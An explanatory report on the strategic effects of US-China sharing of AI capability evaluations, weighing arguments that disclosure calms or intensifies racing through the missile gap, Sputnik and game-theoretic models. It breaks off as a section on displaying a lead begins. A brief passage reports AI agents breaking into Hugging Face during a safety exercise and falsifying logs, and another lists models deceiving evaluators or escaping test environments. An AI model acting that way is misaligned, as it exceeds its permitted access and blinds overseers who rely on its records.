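# Strategic effects of revealing relative AI capability levels to a rival through shared evaluations

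## What shared evaluations tell a rival

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Companies run these tests on their models before release, and some governments have institutes that do the same. An evaluation is shared when a state agrees to give a rival state access to the results, the methods or the testing itself. Governments usually want this for safety reasons, to learn whether the other side's companies are about to release something dangerous. But testers who learn how dangerous a model is generally also learn how capable it is, so two states that share evaluations may find out which is ahead and by how much.

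Researchers and officials disagree about how a state responds to learning where it stands against a rival in AI. A state that learns it is behind may calm down or race harder, while one that learns it is ahead may press its advantage or feel safe enough to slow down. The main current case is the United States and China, which set up a new official dialogue on AI in 2026.

### From a score to a gap

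To test a model's hacking skill, testers might build a copy of a small company's computer network, cut it off from the internet and hide a file on the best-protected machine. They give the model a command line and a time limit, tell it only to fetch the file, and run the test ten times. Seven successes would be an absolute result, meaning that it describes one model's performance on one task. A company could act on it without knowing anything about any other model, for instance by delaying the release until the model has better safeguards.

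The result becomes relative when someone puts another one beside it. If the rival's best model, on the same network and with the same time limit, fetches the file in two runs out of ten, then the first state is ahead on this task. The testers can turn the difference into time as well. They look up which of their own older models managed two runs out of ten, and if that model is nine months old, the rival is roughly nine months behind, at least at this kind of hacking. This distance between the two sides' best systems, in test scores or in months, is the capability gap. The state with the more capable systems is the leader and its closest rival is the trailing state. (The comparison holds only if both sides tested in the same way, which is hard to ensure, and a task that both models always complete shows no gap at all.)

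A state already has its own evaluation results, so it needs only its rival's to learn the capability gap between them. If one state shares its scores and the other does not, only the recipient learns the gap.

Formal models of technology races, which treat the race as a game between players who each want to finish first, distinguish three states of knowledge about capability. Capability is unknown when a side cannot tell how good even its own system is. Information is private when each side knows only its own capability, and public when each side knows both. Exchanging test results moves a race from private towards public information.

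As of late 2026, anyone with an account can test a model that a company has put on sale. Open-weight models are even more exposed. Their developers publish the trained numerical parameters, which others can download, run and modify, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao explained in an interview with The Indian Express. Each government can therefore measure much of what the other side's companies have released, but it cannot measure their unreleased models, which may well be the best ones. Shared evaluations would add the most information about those unreleased models.

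Officials already have a view of the gap before they see a shared test result. President Trump said on 20 November that the United States was leading in AI and China was second, according to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States keeps an advantage but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, as reported by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A test result changes such a belief only if it differs from it or makes a guess nearly certain, so the same score could surprise one government and not another.

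### What a state might share

Test results show the gap outright, because they are the scores themselves. A state could also share things that show much less of it.

A state could share its test methods: the tasks, the scoring rules, and the tools and effort testers use to bring out the most a model can do (elicitation). Suppose Washington sent Beijing the hacking test described above, without any scores. Chinese testers could run it on Chinese models and learn something about them, but they would learn almost nothing about American models. In the terms of the race models, shared methods can move a state from unknown to private information without making anything public. The test would still reveal something about the sender, because testers have little reason to write a task that none of their models will come near for years. The recipient could therefore guess from the hardest tasks what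 the sender expects its models to attempt soon.

Safety findings are what testers have learned about how models misbehave and whether safeguards hold. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, a guidance document from the national standards committee for cybersecurity, already names some of the failures that worry American laboratories, including, according to Zhao, models that deceive their evaluators, break out of test environments, or improve themselves. A general warning like this reveals little about who is ahead. A report that a particular model at a particular laboratory did one of these things reveals more, because a weak model could not have done it.

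The last possibility is an incident notice, which one government sends the other after something has gone wrong. VOA described a 2026 case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. A foreign government that received notice of this would learn that American agents can do at least this much, but not what the best American model can do. It also could not tell from the notice alone how much the incident was due to an unusually able model and how much to unusually poor containment.

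### Corner-cutting and acceleration

People often use "racing" to mean two different reactions. Corner-cutting means giving up safety precautions to gain speed or performance. Acceleration means putting more money, people or computing power into the race. A laboratory that drops its last month of safety testing to launch sooner is cutting corners, even though it spends nothing extra. China's effort to make its own AI chips is acceleration. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave that effort as the reason Chinese firms had ordered so few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced that US licences allow them to buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That effort doesn't show whether Chinese developers test their models more or less carefully than before.

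Corner-cutting makes an accident more likely with each system a developer builds, while acceleration brings powerful systems sooner and leaves everyone less time to prepare. But the extra spending that comes with acceleration can also pay for more safety work, so evidence that a state sped up after learning it was behind does not show that it grew careless. Likewise, a theory that public information makes states more careful does not imply that they will spend less.

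A leader can also use up some of its lead on longer testing or slower development. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that developers might need to "pace" their most advanced work if models outstripped the available safeguards. Zhao pointed out that Amodei's essay pairs this proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China and protection against the theft of model weights. Zhao thinks Beijing is likely to weigh the proposal's competitive consequences along with its safety benefits. That seems right, and it would apply to an offer of shared evaluations too.

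### The dialogue between the United States and China

The present talks go back to the Beijing summit of May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026, for Reuters) reported that the two delegations planned a protocol of best practices to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent told CNBC at the time that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead over China, and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails. Chinese officials give a different reason. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, described the dialogue as a path towards AI that benefits everyone, based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Bessent's remark shows that at least one of the people running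 the talks already treats the US lead as leverage.

The United States and China set the formal terms of their AI dialogue in September. Bessent and the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the two countries' trade negotiations, were to head the dialogue, and they held a first session during trade consultations in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, according to the Chinese Commerce Ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington followed directly, and at its close both governments announced a dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, a further meeting by or in November, and a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed the two official texts together. They match almost word for word, except that the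 American text has "super intelligence" or "SI" wherever the Chinese one has "AI". Trump prefers that term for the technology as a whole, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" covers AI in general, not only some future system.

The published terms do not define what counts as an incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that do grave damage to people or the economy, such as a cyberattack that an AI system launches by accident and that knocks out a hospital. Triolo added that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold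 for telling each other. He also thought that whether the channel lasted would depend on how well it protected sensitive information. A channel that reports only disasters would give a rival far less information about the capability gap than one that reports every escape from a test environment.

Bessent went further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that Washington expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (Reuters' account, carried in The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). This is the closest that either government has come to shared evaluation. But Bessent was only stating an expectation, and it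 concerned testing methods, which the two sides could exchange without revealing how their own models had scored.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The Chinese summary of the meeting included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. On CNBC the next day, Bessent discussed weapons rather than testing, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement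 from the talks contains that agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

The US and China kept competing around the time of the meeting. Three days before it, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. According to AsiaOne, Bessent also said in the CNBC interview that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

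As of early December 2026, neither government has announced any exchange of capability results. The incident channel would carry notices, and the exchange of best practices, if it takes place, would cover methods. A general conversation about risks might include some safety findings. None of these requires either side to disclose a score.

In the most recent development, US officials met on 3 December with the six American companies that had signed the Trump administration's AI accord, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The White House said the companies had agreed to hire an external auditor of model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). This matters indirectly for shared evaluation. Triolo's point about incident reports also applies to test results, since someone at home must collect them before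 a government can share them. Chinese regulators can inspect training data, algorithms and risks before a public launch, Zhao said, but China's current rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing place inside laboratories during development. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

There are four main positions on whether the two governments should go on to share results. The first is that disclosure calms the competition, because a state that knows the real gap can stop preparing for the worst gap it can imagine. The second expects disclosure to intensify the competition, because a trailing state that sees how far behind it is will spend more and risk more to catch up. The third, more hawkish position is that the leader should deliberately show its lead, in the hope that the rival gives up a race it cannot win. The fourth and most cautious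 is that states should share methods and warnings but not scores.

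## The case that disclosure calms the competition

Suppose a government knows only that its rival has somewhere between 10 and 100 missiles. Preparing for too few could lose it a war, while preparing for too many would waste money. Most governments would rather waste the money, so this one builds enough to face 100. The rival, which had only 10, now faces a much larger force than before. It can't see into the first government's factories either, so it assumes the worst and builds more than it needs. Both sides end up with weapons that neither would have bought if each had known the other's true number at the start.

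People who think disclosure calms a competition want to give both governments reliable figures so that neither overestimates the other. In an AI race, the uncertainty is about unreleased models, much as it is about hidden missiles in an arms race. A government that suspects a rival laboratory of hiding a model far ahead of its own might rush its developers through safety testing and spend heavily on data centres. It would have less reason to do either if a shared evaluation showed that the hidden model was barely better than the one the laboratory already sells.

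Defence planners assume the worst. Robert McNamara, then US Secretary of Defense, said in his speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967) that "security depends upon assuming a worst plausible case". This habit can make a technology race more dangerous. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into performance and so raise the risk of a disaster. They add that better information about the rival tends to lower the risk in models of ordinary arms races, where states build up weapons of a known type. In races to develop a new technology, they find that better information can either raise or lower the risk.

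### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

Rivals rarely exchange true figures, which is odd if doing so would save both sides money and trouble. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) explained why, starting from a puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement should nearly always leave both better off than a war would.

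Suppose two states dispute something worth $100, and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $50 minus $20, or $30, from fighting. Any division that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than war. But if each side is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both that much. In this example, no division is better than war for both sides once their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 140 per cent.

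Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same information would agree about the odds. If they disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't, such as the true state of its forces. They could clear this up by talking, and both would gain. The question is then why they don't talk, or why talking doesn't work.

Fearon argues that states have reasons to misrepresent their strength. A weak state may exaggerate it to deter an attack or win concessions, while a strong state may hide it because an enemy that knows what weapons it has can prepare against them. Fearon shows this with a small model in which one state decides how much disputed territory to seize and the other then either accepts the loss or fights. Letting the second state announce beforehand what it would fight for changes nothing, because it would make whichever announcement led to the smallest seizure, true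 or not, so the first state ignores it. To be believed, the second state has to do something that a weaker or less determined state would not want to do, such as mobilising troops, and that can bring war closer.

Fearon's work on war gives supporters of shared evaluations their best theoretical argument. A rival can check a shared test for itself, which makes the result more credible than an announcement, and the test doesn't involve moving troops. Two states developing AI are not at war, but they do bargain, for instance over chip sales or slowing down. If Washington believed its lead was two years and Beijing believed it was three months, Washington would probably ask for more than Beijing was willing to give.

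Disclosure would not address Fearon's other main cause of war, which he calls a commitment problem. Two states may agree about who is stronger and still fail to reach a deal, because one of them would later have a reason to break it. For example, a declining state might fear that a rising one will demand more once it has overtaken it. A LessWrong essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies both mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to commitment problems. If that is right, most of the danger could remain even if both sides knew the exact gap in capabilities. Gartzke raises a more general doubt in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Even if he is right, removing a necessary condition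 would help a good deal.

### The missile gap

A famous example for supporters of disclosure is the "missile gap", the American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which can carry nuclear warheads between continents. The Soviet Union first successfully tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik that October. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev declared the same month that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages".

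American officials had no good way to check. Moscow barred foreigners from most of the country, and the CIA had few well-placed sources there, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history the agency published with the Kennedy Library. Analysts could work out the number of Soviet bombers from decent information about production and the units that flew them. For missiles, they relied much more on indirect evidence, including what they knew of Soviet military thinking, as the CIA (1961) acknowledged in an estimate that June.

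The resulting figures were far too high. The official 1959 estimate projected 35 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by the middle of 1960 and between 140 and 200 a year later, according to a declassified Department of Defense intelligence history. In April 1960, a working group from the armed services and the intelligence agencies reported that it could find only one operational site, the test range at Tyuratam. The missile gap still became an issue in the presidential election that autumn. McNamara recalled in the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise* that an Air Force estimate showing a large Soviet advantage had leaked to Congress.

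The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), a draft talking paper, defended the estimators by arguing that their figures contributed to the crisis without causing it. It put part of the blame on people who publicly compared the Soviet forces that analysts expected with the forces that the United States planned to build. That comparison turned the intelligence agencies' absolute figure into a relative one.

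McNamara took office in January 1961 and made the missile gap his first priority. Within three or four weeks, he and his deputy found that the gap was in America's favour. As he remembered it, the United States had about 6,000 strategic nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 300, and missiles made up only a small part of either force. He told a group of reporters this, thinking he was off the record, and the evening paper announced that there was no missile gap. Republicans, perhaps jokingly, called for the election to be held again.

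Photographs from the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites then gave the intelligence agencies firmer numbers. Their September 1961 estimate, which the State Department has published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), made a "sharp downward revision" to between 10 and 25 launchers that could fire at the United States. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and put the number at about 50. He argued in part that such an aggressive Soviet foreign policy had to have a substantial force behind it, which is the inference a bluff is meant to produce.

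Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only 4. The Soviet figure is accurate, but Washington did not know it that precisely at the time. An estimate from late 1963, published by the State Department, was the first to confirm that the Soviet Union had deployed its first-generation missile on just four launchers at a single complex.

An honest exchange of numbers in 1959 would have ended the scare, but Khrushchev had no reason to agree to one. Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped to convince the Americans that they were far behind, so that they would give up the race and yield to Soviet demands. Fearon's theory predicts that a weaker state will exaggerate in this way. The United States learned the truth from its own cameras, against Soviet wishes, so the episode is evidence about the effects of accurate information but offers little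 evidence about how to get a rival to provide it.

### The build-up that continued

The main difficulty with this example is that the United States kept expanding its missile force after learning that the Soviet Union was behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues count 40 US missiles in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. In his 1967 speech, McNamara gave figures of 1,000 launchers for the land-based Minuteman missile and another 656 on submarines. He was still settling the size of the Minuteman force in November 1962, more than a year after the September estimate and almost two years after he had found that the gap favoured the United States.

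McNamara explained why in the WGBH interview. A missile ordered in 1962 would take five to seven years to reach the field, so he had to match it against the Soviet force of the late 1960s. He estimated that force from the number of missiles the Soviet Union would be able to produce by then. This gave a wide range, and he planned for the "most probable worst case" within it. Carl Kaysen of the National Security Council staff thought that about 400 Minutemen would be enough. McNamara conceded that Kaysen may well have been right, and suspected that Kaysen had planned for the likeliest Soviet force rather than the worst one. If so, about 600 missiles resulted from worst-case planning, not from a mistake about how many missiles the Soviet Union had in 1961.

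The intelligence agencies were by then forecasting fairly well. In September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, and the later estimate counted 105 to 120 in operation in October 1963. In March 1963 they reported no sign that the Soviet Union was even trying to match American numbers, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–4–63* (1963). But McNamara had some reason to be cautious about the more distant future. A few years later, in a *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he raised the forecast for the 1968 fiscal year from the agencies' 514 to 582 launchers to between 600 and 700.

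Congress also kept urging McNamara to buy more missiles. The chief of the Air Force wanted 3,000 Minutemen, and the general in charge of the bombers and missiles had asked for 10,000. McNamara believed that each side reacts to what the other actually builds. In the speech published by the Department of Defense as *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he argued that a heavy American missile defence would give the Soviet Union a strong motive to add enough missiles to cancel it out. Better information would not weaken that motive, and might well strengthen it.

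So false belief explains only part of the American build-up, and probably more of the beginning than of the end. Bird and Bird write that after the Soviet successes of 1957 the United States started or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and that the corrected estimate gave it the first sound basis in over seven years for putting its weapons purchases in order. McNamara could also cite the correction to Congress, which he had to keep reminding that the United States was already superior. Without it he might have ended up nearer to the 3,000 missiles the Air Force wanted, though nobody can know.

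The American atomic bomb project of the Second World War is a similar case. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that American uncertainty about Germany's progress was one reason the project put speed before safety. The physicist Edward Teller had feared that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere, and he privately urged a delay for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." (Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to President Roosevelt, but they cite a 1947 issue of Newsweek, and Roosevelt died in 1945.) Einstein was speaking only for himself and with hindsight. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested its first bomb that July.

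### The argument applied to AI

A government planning its AI programme faces the same problem McNamara did. It must choose chips and data centres now for models that nobody has trained yet, while a shared evaluation describes a model that already exists. To reduce this kind of worst-case planning, two states would need to repeat the exchange often or share something about their plans as well as their scores.

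Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) made an early case for openness about what AI systems can do. Christiano had helped to start ARC Evals, a team that tested models for dangerous abilities, and he wanted it to publish more of its tasks, results, and findings on the strengths and weaknesses of AI agents. His main reason was that people who underestimate a model take too few precautions with it. For example, a company may protect its systems too lightly against theft, or wrongly assume that a model can't tell a test from real use. He also thought that governments respond to AI mostly according to what they believe it can do. He wrote that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

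Christiano accepted that information about model capabilities also speeds up AI development, since people who discover that models are better than they thought will invest more. As a "wild guess", he put the benefits at five to ten times the harm from this acceleration. He reasoned partly that early investment uses up the easy improvements, which slows progress later. For AI agents, he guessed that speeding up progress by a day now would slow it by half a day later. He also guessed that an extra day later, when systems are more powerful and researchers can study the real dangers, is worth at least two days now. On those two guesses, the harm from acceleration roughly cancels out. He added that the people who push AI forward fastest already know their models well, so published results mostly inform everyone else.

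Christiano's argument applies only in part to rival states, because he was writing about developers, policymakers and the public. He worried about developers who underestimate AI and should be alarmed by the truth, unlike the American planners of the missile gap, who overestimated their rival and should have been reassured by it. A government that has underrated its rival's models would also be alarmed by an accurate test result, and it might respond with more safety work or with more money for the race. Christiano thought extra enthusiasm would speed up AI development only a little, because the keenest developers were already running short of chips, money and trained researchers. This is less reassuring for governments, which may have large resources they have not yet used.

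In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technologist Eric Drexler wants rival states to verify some things about each other while keeping others hidden, which he calls structured transparency. The two sides would use agreed technical benchmarks to confirm what a system can do, or that it stays within a limit, without seeing how it works. For instance, they might agree on a hacking test and a maximum score, and learn only whether each new model stayed below it. Drexler expects the full version to depend on provably secure software, which he thinks AI will help produce, but he sees little risk in starting joint work on verification methods and safety standards now.

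Drexler supports the calming view only up to a point, because he wants some uncertainty to remain. He argues that no state can currently be confident of winning an AI race, which gives all of them a reason to cooperate. If it became clear who was winning, the losing side might see a threat to its existence and turn to extreme measures. He mentions a nuclear explosion high above the leading state's coast, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck data centres for hundreds of kilometres around. A pass-or-fail check of the kind just described would suit him because it could settle fears about one dangerous ability while leaving both sides unsure who was ahead. But a government that plans for the worst would still do so for everything the check left out.

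## The case that disclosure intensifies the competition

Disclosing accurate capability levels may lead a government to race harder if it had underestimated its rival, or had guessed about right without being sure. It can also calm a government that had overestimated its rival. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman applied the idea to AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), which models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They were surprised to find that the danger was lowest when no team knew how capable any team was, including itself.

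They found one partial exception. When teams don't much mind losing to each other, and taking risks matters more than skill, it can be safer for each team to know everyone's capability than to know only its own. The United States and China care a great deal about losing to each other, so people who fear disclosure can fairly claim that the exception doesn't apply to these two countries.

Critics can argue that disclosure might intensify a race in four ways. It could reveal that the race is close, prove that a capability is possible, help people at home who want more spending, or warn a trailing state that it is about to lose.

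### A close race

Suppose Washington and Beijing both believe that Washington leads by a year, and a shared evaluation shows that the lead is six weeks. Both sides spend about six weeks on safety testing before deploying a new model. Neither government had thought that those weeks could determine who leads, but now they could. The trailing state may draw level if it skips its tests, and the leader may stay ahead if it skips its own. Each also has to consider that the other is making the same calculation. Extra money looks more useful too, since one more data centre might now determine who wins.

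Disclosure intensifies competition only when the gap is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states which learn they are far apart compete less, while states which learn they are close cut safety sharply to win. They add that scientists on the American atomic bomb project and in the Soviet biological weapons programme cited a rival's potential to catch up as a reason to put performance before safety. Those scientists acted on fear rather than shared figures, and the Americans greatly overestimated Germany. Their behaviour shows that people take more risks when they believe a race is close, but an honest exchange of figures would have calmed the Americans.

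### Proof that it can be done

Developers have to choose which goals to pursue without knowing which are achievable. If Chinese officials learned from a shared evaluation that an unreleased American model could break into a well-defended network without human help, they would know that today's methods, or something close to them, were enough to build such a model. Chinese laboratories could then move researchers and chips to that goal with much less fear of wasting them, even though the test result would not explain how to reach it.

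In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company published charts showing that the model's results improved with more reasoning time, but it did not disclose the training method. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with comparable scores, and credited o1 in its paper with introducing the approach. DeepSeek may well have been working on the idea already, so nobody outside the company can say how much time the announcement saved it.

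Companies already advertise what their new models can do, so a shared evaluation of released models would add little to this problem. But if the model is unreleased, the evaluation would give the rival a head start equal to the time between the test and the launch.

### An argument for spending

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is currently racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. They think much of the lobbying behind the story of a race comes from the American technology industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign threats. They warn that if the story becomes widely believed, China may feel compelled to race.

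A published ranking would give such groups something official to cite, whatever it showed. Companies could ask for money to catch up if their state trailed, or to stay ahead if it led. But advocates can argue for spending without a ranking. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, had no shared test results in 2024 when it recommended a programme like the wartime atomic bomb project to develop AI that matches humans across most mental work. Official figures might instead restrain this kind of advocacy, as the corrected missile estimates helped McNamara resist calls for thousands more missiles.

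### Sputnik

The best-known case of a country reacting to a rival's success is the American response to Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The US government had plenty of warning. In the summer of 1955, both countries announced plans to launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific programme due to begin in July 1957. The National Security Council had already advised President Eisenhower that whichever country launched first would gain prestige, and that others would draw conclusions about its missiles. American intelligence thought a Soviet launch was possible in 1957, and that summer a Soviet magazine published instructions for radio amateurs on how to pick up the satellite's signals.

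The United States could probably have launched a satellite first. In September 1956 the Army's Jupiter-C rocket climbed to about 1,100 kilometres carrying an inert final stage. With a working one, it might have put a small satellite into orbit. But the government had given the project to Vanguard, a Navy-run programme, partly to keep it separate from military missiles.

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik 1, an 84-kilogram satellite, and radio amateurs around the world picked up its signal. Sputnik 2, which weighed about half a tonne and carried a dog, followed a month later. Donald Quarles, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower privately that the Army could have launched a satellite a year or more earlier. Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik 1 did not raise his apprehensions by "one iota".

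Many Americans were much more worried. Lyndon Johnson, the Democratic leader in the Senate, opened hearings in November on American missile and satellite programmes, after an aide advised him that the issue could ruin the Republicans and make him president. In December Vanguard's first attempt to orbit a satellite rose about a metre, fell back and exploded in front of the press. It was a test flight, the first with all three of the rocket's stages working, but publicity had presented it as the American answer to Sputnik. The Army, which had also received permission to try, launched the satellite Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958, just under four months after Sputnik.

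The United States had now shown that it could launch a satellite too, but its response kept growing. In February 1958 the Defense Department created the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to fund advanced military technology. In September Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years, much of it for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages. NASA, the civilian space agency, opened in October. The National Science Foundation's budget more than tripled in a year, from $40 million to $134 million. All of these measures sped up the American effort, but most of them had little to do with cutting corners, and the education money would have been useful even without a race.

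An earlier announcement allows a rough estimate of how much information and spectacle each contributed to the alarm over Sputnik. In late August 1957, less than six weeks before Sputnik, the Soviet news agency reported a successful test of an intercontinental missile, the same type of rocket that later carried the satellite. The missile was the greater military danger, yet the report caused far less alarm. Information explains part of the difference. Americans could doubt a press statement but not a satellite passing overhead, and Sputnik was several times heavier than anything Vanguard planned to launch, which suggested a powerful rocket. But spectacle probably explains most of the difference, because Sputnik was the first artificial satellite and anyone with the right radio could listen to it.

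Secret information also led to demands for more spending. That spring, before Sputnik, Eisenhower had asked a committee of outside experts to study how the country could survive a nuclear attack. In November it gave him the classified Gaither Report, which recommended spending tens of billions of dollars on missiles and fallout shelters. Eisenhower accepted only part of the advice. The committee finished its work during the uproar over Sputnik, so its alarm cannot be attributed to the secret evidence alone.

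### Attack before the lead arrives

Instead of spending more, a trailing state that expects to lose could damage the leader's programme while it still can. The reason to do so is the commitment problem that Fearon identified as a cause of war. In the earlier $100 dispute, war costs each side $20, so evenly matched states each expect $30 from fighting. Suppose the two states are evenly matched this year, but the leader's new AI will give it a 90 per cent chance of winning next year. The trailing state would then expect to lose $10 by fighting, so it would have to accept whatever the leader offered, even nothing.

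The leader could promise today to hand over $40 next year. Both states would gain from this, and the leader would keep $60 instead of the $30 it expects from a war now. But nobody could force the leader to keep its promise once it was stronger. A trailing state that foresees this may prefer to fight this year. Its knowledge creates the risk of war, because it would have no reason to fight if it did not know that the leader would be stronger next year.

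Fearon illustrates a related danger with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same mechanism underlies both these attacks, which exploit the advantage of striking first, and preventive wars, which a state starts before its rival grows stronger. A rival could have both motives for sabotaging an AI laboratory, since a cyberattack works best on a victim that doesn't expect it.

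*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models when a state attacks a rival to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. The rival works towards the weapons in two stages, and the watching state gets only occasional news of its progress. Even if the bomb would shift power enough to make a war worthwhile, the watching state does not attack as soon as the programme starts, because waiting delays the losses of war and the programme may be making no progress. It attacks when it learns that the programme has reached the second stage, or when it has gone so long without news that it suspects this has happened. If it attacks on suspicion, it may start a "mistaken" war against a programme still in its first stage.

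To test this, Bas and Coe used American intelligence estimates of how long each nuclear programme would take. They counted a programme as nearing success if the low end of the estimate was four years or less. Their data on attacks included the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 and Israel's strike on Syria in 2007, but left out strikes that they judged to be punishment. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, the likelihood of a preventive attack was about 6 per cent when success seemed less than four years away, and 1.9 per cent when it seemed further off. Serious consideration of an attack was more than fourteen times as likely when success seemed near. So the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the fact that a state is arming. Attacks were rare even when success seemed near, so the exact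 percentages are imprecise.

A shared evaluation would improve monitoring, and Bas and Coe also examine this in their model. They find that better monitoring generally makes mistaken wars rarer but war as a whole more likely, because the watching state more often catches a programme in its second stage. The opposite can happen if monitoring is poor to begin with and the watching state is quick to attack. Better monitoring then produces more reports that the programme is still in its first stage, which make an attack less urgent.

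Rendall and colleagues point out several obstacles to attacking a major AI programme: leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war over an activity that looks harmless. But they think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They consider this especially likely if the rival's leading AI systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A shared evaluation might reveal such improvement.

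A trailing state could not work out from one test score how long it had left to act, because AI development has no agreed endpoint comparable to a working bomb. With a series of scores, its analysts could project a trend. Regular exchanges might therefore do the most to reduce worst-case planning, but they could also lead a frightened government to think it had a deadline to act.

### An exchange between officials

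Supporters of disclosure can reply that Sputnik was a one-sided triumph, and that much of the American reaction came from public humiliation. In an agreed exchange, both governments would give and receive results, and officials could keep them confidential. If only a few ministries saw the scores, a senator could make little use of them in hearings. Agreeing to the exchange might also build some trust, and Armstrong and colleagues concede in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

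The reply is persuasive about domestic pressure as long as the results stay secret, but the classified Gaither Report reached the newspapers within weeks. Officials who wanted more money or an end to the exchange would have a motive to leak an unfavourable score.

Confidentiality would offer less protection against the other dangers. Governments can direct their laboratories towards a goal newly shown to be achievable without telling the public why. If the race turned out to be close, a two-way exchange could be worse than a one-sided disclosure, because both governments would learn that a few weeks spent on testing might decide who wins. The officials who received the results would include, or at least advise, the people with the power to order sabotage.

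## The case for showing a lead to discourage the rival

A government can also use disclosure to gain an advantage over a rival. Supporters of this approach would have Washington show Beijing a test result if it might lead Chinese leaders to give up, waste money or accept American terms, and withhold any result that might help Chinese laboratories work out how to respond.

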